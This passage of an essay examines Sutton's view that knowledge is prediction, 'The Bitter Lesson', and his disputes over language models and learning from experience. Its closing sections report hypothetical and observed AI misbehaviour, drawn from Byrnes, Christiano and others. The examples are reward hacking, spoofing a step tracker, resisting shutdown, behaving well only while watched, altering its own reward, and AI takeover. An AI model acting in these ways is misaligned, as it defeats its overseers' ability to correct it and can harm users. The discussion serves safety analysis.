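Ring tried to close that gap with a thought experiment. In his view, saying "my keys are in my pocket" means predicting that I will feel them if I put my hand in my pocket. He describes a simulated robot with a camera, a finger that registers touch, and a few movements, and builds twelve layers of predictions on top of them. In these terms, a wall is something the robot can roll alongside while still being able to turn, roll up to it and touch it. In a doorway, the robot predicts that it would soon touch something if it turned left or right, and would soon reach a room if it rolled forward. A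 robot with this concept of a doorway would learn from failing to get through one, which is what Sutton had asked for. But Ring picked every prediction by hand and assumed a perfect learning system, and he leaves open how an agent could choose its own predictions.

### Is knowledge prediction?

The seventh of Sutton's "Fourteen Declarative Principles of Experience-Oriented Intelligence" is labelled "knowledge is prediction" and covers all knowledge of the world. Sutton adds that "is" should be read as "is well thought of as", and that a softer version without the word "all" would still be interesting. Most objections are to the claim that all knowledge is prediction. The softer version is easy to accept, and the evidence from the robots supports it.

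State capitals are hard for a machine to check for itself. Sutton used "Springfield is the capital of Illinois" as an example of the static knowledge typical of databases. An agent could turn this fact into a prediction, for instance that it will find a star beside Springfield if it opens an atlas at Illinois. But if the atlas had a misprint, the prediction would fail even though the fact was still true. The agent could consult more atlases, or travel to Springfield and look for the legislature, but most of these tests amount to asking people, so the machine would still depend on human judgment. Facts about the past are even harder to check because the evidence may be gone, and Ring only hopes that predictions could one day represent ancient Rome.

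In his later lecture slides, Sutton admits that there is "quite a gap" between such facts and experience. He answers that because experience is an agent's only access to the world, everything the agent knows about the world is a fact about its experience. That doesn't follow, because a detective who learns about a murder only from footprints still knows something about the murder. Sutton also sets mathematics aside, on the grounds that it is true in any world and so isn't knowledge of this one. This removes a difficult case for his theory, since a computer can check a proof without any sensors.

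The verification principle uncomfortably resembles logical positivism, which Sutton had meant to discuss. Philosophers objected that no number of observations can verify a general law, and that no observation seems to verify the positivists' own rule that a meaningful statement must be verifiable. The verification principle avoids both objections as long as it is advice about maintaining machines, because an agent needs only a good estimate of how often a law holds, and advice doesn't have to be verifiable. But Sutton also says that a test specifies what a statement "really means in detail", which is much the same claim the positivists made.

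Another objection to positivism applies even to the advice. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that we test beliefs against experience together, not one at a time. If a robot tries to sit and ends up on the floor, perhaps the thing wasn't a chair, the robot's leg slipped, or its balance sensor was faulty. The robot can conclude from the failure that something is wrong, but not what. Many overlapping predictions can help, because a faulty balance sensor would make other predictions wrong too. Horde's demons mostly learn their own answers separately and don't compare predictions in this way to find the cause of an error.

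Each check might itself need checking, and so on without end. General value functions avoid this by predicting the sensor's readings themselves, so a prediction about a thermometer is correct if it matches what the thermometer reads. But if the thermometer breaks, the agent can learn to predict the broken thermometer's readings very accurately. Janjua and colleagues report that the sensors at the water plant get dirty and give unreliable readings, and that the operators clean them by hand. Sutton's principle would have machines do most of the correcting that people do now, but somebody would still have to decide which signals to trust.

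Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, object that accuracy isn't enough for knowledge, even with perfect sensors. A program that outputs random numbers will sometimes be exactly right. In a similar case from philosophy, a driver passes through a district full of fake barn fronts and happens to look at the only real barn. The driver is right to think it is a barn, but only by luck. A longer record makes luck less likely, but Kearney and Pilarski point out that an agent can't test a prediction in every possible situation, and that nothing in the world determines which situations should count.

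They also give an example with data, in which two learners predicted the elbow angle of a robotic arm over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. One learner's predictions rose and fell before the angle did. The other learner's predictions only followed the current angle and did not anticipate changes, yet their error was lower throughout. *Horde* counts a prediction as accurate to the extent that its numbers match what happens, so by that standard the second learner had the better knowledge.

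Sutton's twelfth principle suggests a reply, since it has the mind continually assess how useful the parts of its picture of the world are. An agent could try controlling the arm with each prediction and keep the one that worked better. This is sensible, but it judges predictions by their usefulness for a purpose instead of their match with experience. *Making Meaning* (2019) raises a more basic concern, that difficulties with tasks such as reasoning about objects seem to indicate a problem with the foundations of the approach.

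### "The Bitter Lesson"

"The Bitter Lesson" (2019) gives Sutton's second argument against entering knowledge by hand, which is based on the falling price of computing and hardly mentions verification. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay the same, in which case the best way to improve a system is to add what people know about the problem. But over a period slightly longer than one project, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it do better. If the price halves every two years, for example, the same money buys ten times as much computing in just under seven years, which matches the gain from a piece of chess knowledge that saves nine tenths of the searching.

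Sutton draws on four histories:

| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive search, by 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search and learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s, then deep learning |
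| Computer vision | Edges and simple geometric shapes | Deep neural networks with few built-in assumptions |

The lesson is bitter because the researchers' knowledge helps at first, and they enjoy adding it, but later it stops helping and gets in the way. Sutton concludes that people should build in only the methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning, and leave out what people have already discovered. He allows that human knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but says that in practice they have, partly because time spent on one is taken from the other.

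The 2001 argument lacks this record. It explains why a system that people have to correct will be brittle, but it doesn't show that a machine could do the correcting any better, or where it would get the resources to test so many claims. In his slides, Sutton uses the later essay to address this gap. When someone proposes building in useful abstractions first and connecting them to experience afterwards, he answers that this has never worked at scale and tells them to remember "The Bitter Lesson".

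The 2019 argument doesn't explain how a machine knows that it is right. More computing power lets a system consider more possibilities, but it also needs a way to identify the good ones. In Go the rules provide this, because every game of self-play ends in a win or a loss. Speech and vision systems mostly learned from recordings and pictures that people had labeled, which Sutton doesn't count as experience. Their history therefore supports using more computation but is poor evidence for verification. The 2019 essay treats Deep Blue as a victory for general methods, although in 2001 Sutton had used its hand-tuned scoring function as an example of knowledge that a machine couldn't check.

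## Learning from experience and the dispute over language models

Large language models are a difficult case for Sutton. They are neural networks that learn first to predict human text and then, usually, from feedback on their answers. They use enormous amounts of computing, as "The Bitter Lesson" recommends, but almost everything they start from was written by people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, a former student who had worked on AlphaGo, grant that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities. But they argue that AI companies have used up most of the text that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that this text doesn't contain discoveries people haven't made, such as new theorems. To go further, they argue, an agent needs data that improves as the agent does, which its own experience can provide.

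### The era of experience

Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind and the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, which checks whether each step of a proof is valid. People therefore supplied only about one proof in a thousand, but AlphaProof started with those proofs, and the figures don't show how it would have done without them.

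Silver and Sutton expect agents to change in four ways. An agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations, so a health assistant could learn over months what helps a particular person sleep. It would act through more than text, for example by running programs or operating a robotic arm in a laboratory, and observe the results. Its rewards would be grounded, meaning they would come from the consequences of its actions. It would also plan with a world model. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the health assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, then correct the model if a prediction failed.

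People can still give a grounded reward. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty gives one, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and rates it gives what Silver and Sutton call a prejudgement. They think prejudgement limits how well an agent can perform, because the agent can never discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

Much of this repeats Sutton's 2001 demand that machines be able to check their own beliefs. The robot that tries to sit on a chair and the assistant that monitors a heart rate both learn from what happens, and the world model consists of conditional predictions. But the 2001 essays were about whether a machine's beliefs are correct, while a reward measures only whether things went well. For example, an assistant could learn that evening walks help someone sleep but be wrong about the reason.

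The new part is a reward function that users can adjust. A neural network would compute the reward, a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. Suppose that for the request "improve my fitness" the reward starts out as hours slept plus steps divided by 5,000. A day with 8 hours of sleep and 5,000 steps scores 8 + 1 = 9, while a day with 5 hours of sleep and 25,000 steps scores 5 + 5 = 10, so the assistant encourages the user to walk more and sleep less. When the user complains of exhaustion, the system halves the weight on steps. The two days now score 8.5 and 7.5, and the assistant favors the day with more sleep. A little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning from heart rates and step counts. Sutton had complained in 2001 that people kept too many responsibilities for themselves, and under this scheme they would still be responsible for saying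 what they want.

### Patel's objections

Silver and Sutton think the move to experience may already have started with language models, and they allow that a language model could choose or evaluate actions inside a larger planning system. Sutton was much more critical in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a language model can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. In his view, it has no goal, so nothing makes one answer better than another. It also has no ground truth, meaning nothing that would show during normal use whether it had said the right thing.

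The complaint that language models lack goals goes back to the idea that purpose is the mark of mind. Jin (2026) reported in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning") that Sutton quoted William James again at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and said that language models are so limited because they have no goals.

Patel replied that a language model already does what Sutton was asking for, since it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) and training adjusts it according to how wrong the prediction was. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, so it is an action rather than a response from the world. He also said that predicting tokens isn't a real goal, because the model doesn't influence the tokens it predicts. Each answer is right about a different stage, so they don't conflict, even though the token is an action in the first and an observation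 in the second. During training, the tokens are observations that the model can't affect, while in use the same network produces them as actions and no text arrives to correct it.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who disagrees with Sutton about much else, finds this just as odd. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) says this training turns the observation that the next letter is "a" into the behavior of writing "a". Nothing like that happens when a person hears a word, because the sound doesn't include instructions for moving the tongue.

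Still, Sutton underrates what text contains. Suppose a laboratory report describes dropping a ball from 20 metres and gives the time it took to land. A language model that predicts "about two seconds" has predicted the outcome of the drop as well as the text of the report. It fails the verification principle because it can't drop a ball to check the report, but a system can have a model of the world without being able to check it.

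Patel also pointed out that models learn in context, from what they have read or written during the current session. A model working on a math problem, for example, may detect that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton said that the model still wouldn't be surprised by anything that happened and wouldn't change as a result. The joint paper, however, states in a footnote that a system learning by trial and error may adapt by any means, such as adapting in context to feedback from the environment.

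Patel's best objection was about adding reinforcement learning to a language model. A model had by then won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, so it seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics differs from the physical world because an agent can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions, whereas it has to learn how the world works. He had argued earlier that a language model can't give an agent useful prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about the truth, and without a goal there is no truth to have beliefs about. Once there is a goal, however, some answers are right, and what the model learned from text can be prior knowledge by Sutton's own definition. That left him with the historical argument of "The Bitter Lesson", that researchers who start from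 human knowledge get locked into it.

They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat without being poisoned, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but called such learning a small thing on top of prediction and trial and error, and said that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's interview he added that a child who hears the word "Paris" still has to find the muscle movements that produce it. That is a good point about speech, but the child would never arrive at "Paris" without someone to copy. When food may be poisonous, copying also spares the learner trial and error that could be fatal.

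Sutton doesn't object to inherited knowledge. He expects people to copy a trained AI so that the next one needn't start from nothing, and he told Patel that this would matter much more than learning from people. The copy would start with many beliefs it had never tested. But unlike human text, those beliefs would be about the kind of actions and sensations the copy itself has, so it could keep testing them.

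### Oak Lab and the big world

In July 2026 Sutton and Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the company of the game programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sutton's announcement that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. In the long term, the lab wants to build an agent that has a trillion weights (adjustable numbers) and keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since just storing that many weights would probably take more than 20 watts.

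Their case for continual learning is based on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents. Even if two equally complex AI systems were the largest in existence, neither could hold a complete model of the other. Every agent must therefore rely on very rough approximations, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. For example, a new employee has to learn what a particular client likes, which nobody could have taught them beforehand.

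Javed and Sutton doubt that more computing power will eventually solve the problem. One of their reasons, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so there is more to model. The paper contrasts their view with the "platonic representation hypothesis" from Huh and colleagues. If that hypothesis holds, an agent trained on enough varied simulations might converge on the process that generates reality, and would then be ready for the real world without further learning.

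Even if the world is as big as Sutton thinks, that doesn't rule out starting from human text, and Javed agrees. He says companies can do as much pre-training (the initial training on text) as they like, and that post-training (the later adjustment by feedback) is fine too. He objects, in Sequoia Capital's interview, that the model then stops learning, or, as Sutton puts it, "the weights never change". Javed mentioned an exception, the autocomplete model in the coding tool Cursor, which its makers update using its users' behavior. But the update pools data from many people, and Javed wants to be able to teach his own copy something specific. Silver has taken a harder line. His new lab, Ineffable Intelligence, plans a system with no pre-training and no imitation, according to the lab's investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

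An engineer can't just leave training on, because adjusting a network to fit one new example can damage what it has learned about everything else. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that it is "totally curable", and proposed giving each weight its own step size, which the system would also learn. If a new example calls for a change of 1 in two weights with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, the first moves by 0.1 and the second, which may hold older knowledge, by only 0.0001. His group's "continual backprop" algorithm also keeps adding new units with random weights, because an ordinary network starts out random and gradually loses that variety. Javed doubts that anyone could apply these methods to a finished language model, because they have to learn how to learn from the start. He doesn't object to pre-training, but he would want to redo it from scratch.

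The lab is named after Sutton's Oak architecture, whose name is short for "options and knowledge". Given the history of Horde, its most interesting feature is that the agent would set its own questions. According to the abstract of *The Oak Architecture*, a 2025 talk, the agent would construct features of its experience and turn them into subtasks for itself. Hu (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* ("Turing Award winner Richard Sutton") that Sutton said in Shanghai that a proper world model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" The answer would be a conditional prediction of the kind he described in 2000, though very different from predicting a light sensor's reading eight seconds ahead. Sutton admitted that nobody can build the architecture yet, and said that general intelligence might take 5, 10 or even 20 years.

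Sutton now calls language models both a positive and a negative example of "The Bitter Lesson". They made it possible to use far more computing than before, but he predicts that they will eventually be held back because the internet is finite. He also told Sequoia Capital that the big question about any store of knowledge is what keeps it correct, a question he also asked in 2001. His answer for language models is that people corrected them in post-training and then froze them. Oak is meant to be a mind that keeps changing without "drifting off into crazy land", but it has not yet achieved this.

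### Can a language model discover anything?

In a June 2026 speech, Sutton argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes his argument that discovery needs variation, evaluation and selective retention, meaning that a system has to produce different ideas, find out which are good, and keep those. In his view, a model that has only learned to imitate examples can produce a good new idea by chance, but the idea is lost because the model can't recognise that it is good.

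Sutton limited this claim to "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its own output while it runs. He said AlphaProof, AlphaGo and even Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model, are capable of true discovery, because a proof can pass a formal check and a program can pass its tests.

Mathematical results from 2026 rule out any broader version of the claim. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott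 Aaronson, November 2026) noted that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared the same month.

Whether these results count against Sutton's narrower claim depends on how the companies trained the systems. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Companies were already using reinforcement learning on written reasoning in 2025, and Byrnes gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. The systems of 2026 very likely used it too. We can't tell from the finished proofs how much of the ability came from this training and how much from text. But if checkable answers mattered a lot, the results are good evidence for the verification principle, because AI would have advanced fastest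 where a machine could test what it had produced.

However, imitating and evaluating are not as distinct as Sutton's argument requires. Human text contains many examples of people finding their own mistakes. A model that learned only to imitate such text could learn to write "this step doesn't follow" in the right places, and would then be evaluating its work without ever having received a reward. To test Sutton's claim, researchers would have to give such a model plenty of time on open problems, with no checker and no reinforcement learning, and the famous results of 2026 don't provide that test.

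Sutton's other defence is that mathematics is special. In 2026 he explained to Sequoia Capital that mathematicians already know the permitted operations, and that Lean will take a system from one state of a proof to the next. The system therefore doesn't need to learn how its world works, a problem Sutton thinks nobody has solved. Mathematics does differ from fields such as drug development, where trials take years. But this defence also weakens the case for the era of experience, because Silver and Sutton chose AlphaProof as their leading example. Success in mathematics would then be weak evidence that either language models or experiential agents can cope with the physical world. Programming provides somewhat broader evidence, since real software has users and breaks in unexpected ways, but testing it still costs far less than a drug trial.

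### Who corrects the reward?

A machine that learns from consequences will also learn to get rewards in ways that people didn't intend. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents that think in non-human ways may be harder to interpret. But they also see advantages, such as that an agent could notice it was causing distress and change its behavior. Physical experiments take time, which may slow down AI that improves itself. People could also correct a bad reward by trial and error. If a system started turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

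Byrnes agrees that future AI will look more like reinforcement learning agents, but thinks this plan for controlling them will fail. Developers already correct rewards by trial and error. In the video game *Coast Runners*, for example, a boat learned to collect points by spinning in circles while on fire. A programmer can stop such an agent, fix the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to work well for a long time, until an agent is good enough at planning to foresee that its programmers will change its goals. It will then plan around the change, perhaps by behaving well while they are watching.

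He applies this to the fitness assistant. If the reward depends on the step count from a wearable tracker, the assistant could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from turning it off. In the two-level scheme, the user's complaints would change the reward, but complaints are also signals from the environment. An agent that can fake a step count may also be able to fake or prevent a complaint.

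A correct reward wouldn't be enough either. An agent judges its plans by its value function, which can differ from the reward for things the agent has never tried. Byrnes compares this with people who avoid an addictive drug because they judge it to be bad, even though taking it would be rewarding. Some addicts even take medicine that blocks the reward. This is admirable in a person, but an AI that altered its own reward to keep its present aims would be much more worrying. It would already have acted before the reward could correct its judgment.

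Byrnes also thinks that Silver and Sutton overlook a safety benefit of training on human data. Today's language models are mostly decent to people because they take their habits from human writing. An agent that learned everything from rewards wouldn't inherit those habits, and he expects it to be indifferent to people unless someone finds a reward function that makes it care.

Sutton's own remarks are more relaxed than his joint paper. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him calling AI development an "unalloyed good". He told Patel that AI or augmented humans will inevitably take over from people as they are now. He gave four reasons: humanity has no unified government, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. He wants the change to be voluntary, but he asked whether there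 are any universal values to give an AI. Patel answered that parents teach their children to be honest without first settling what morality is.

In 2025 Byrnes was not very worried about language models with some reinforcement learning added. He commented under his post that a system able to learn that right answers are good can learn, the same way, that flagrant lying and cheating are bad, and he expected companies to fix OpenAI's o3's dishonesty very soon. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was less hopeful in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

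Christiano also warned that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. By Sutton's standard such a system has excellent knowledge, because it predicted what the grader wanted, acted on that prediction and found it correct. Christiano says in Patel's later interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.
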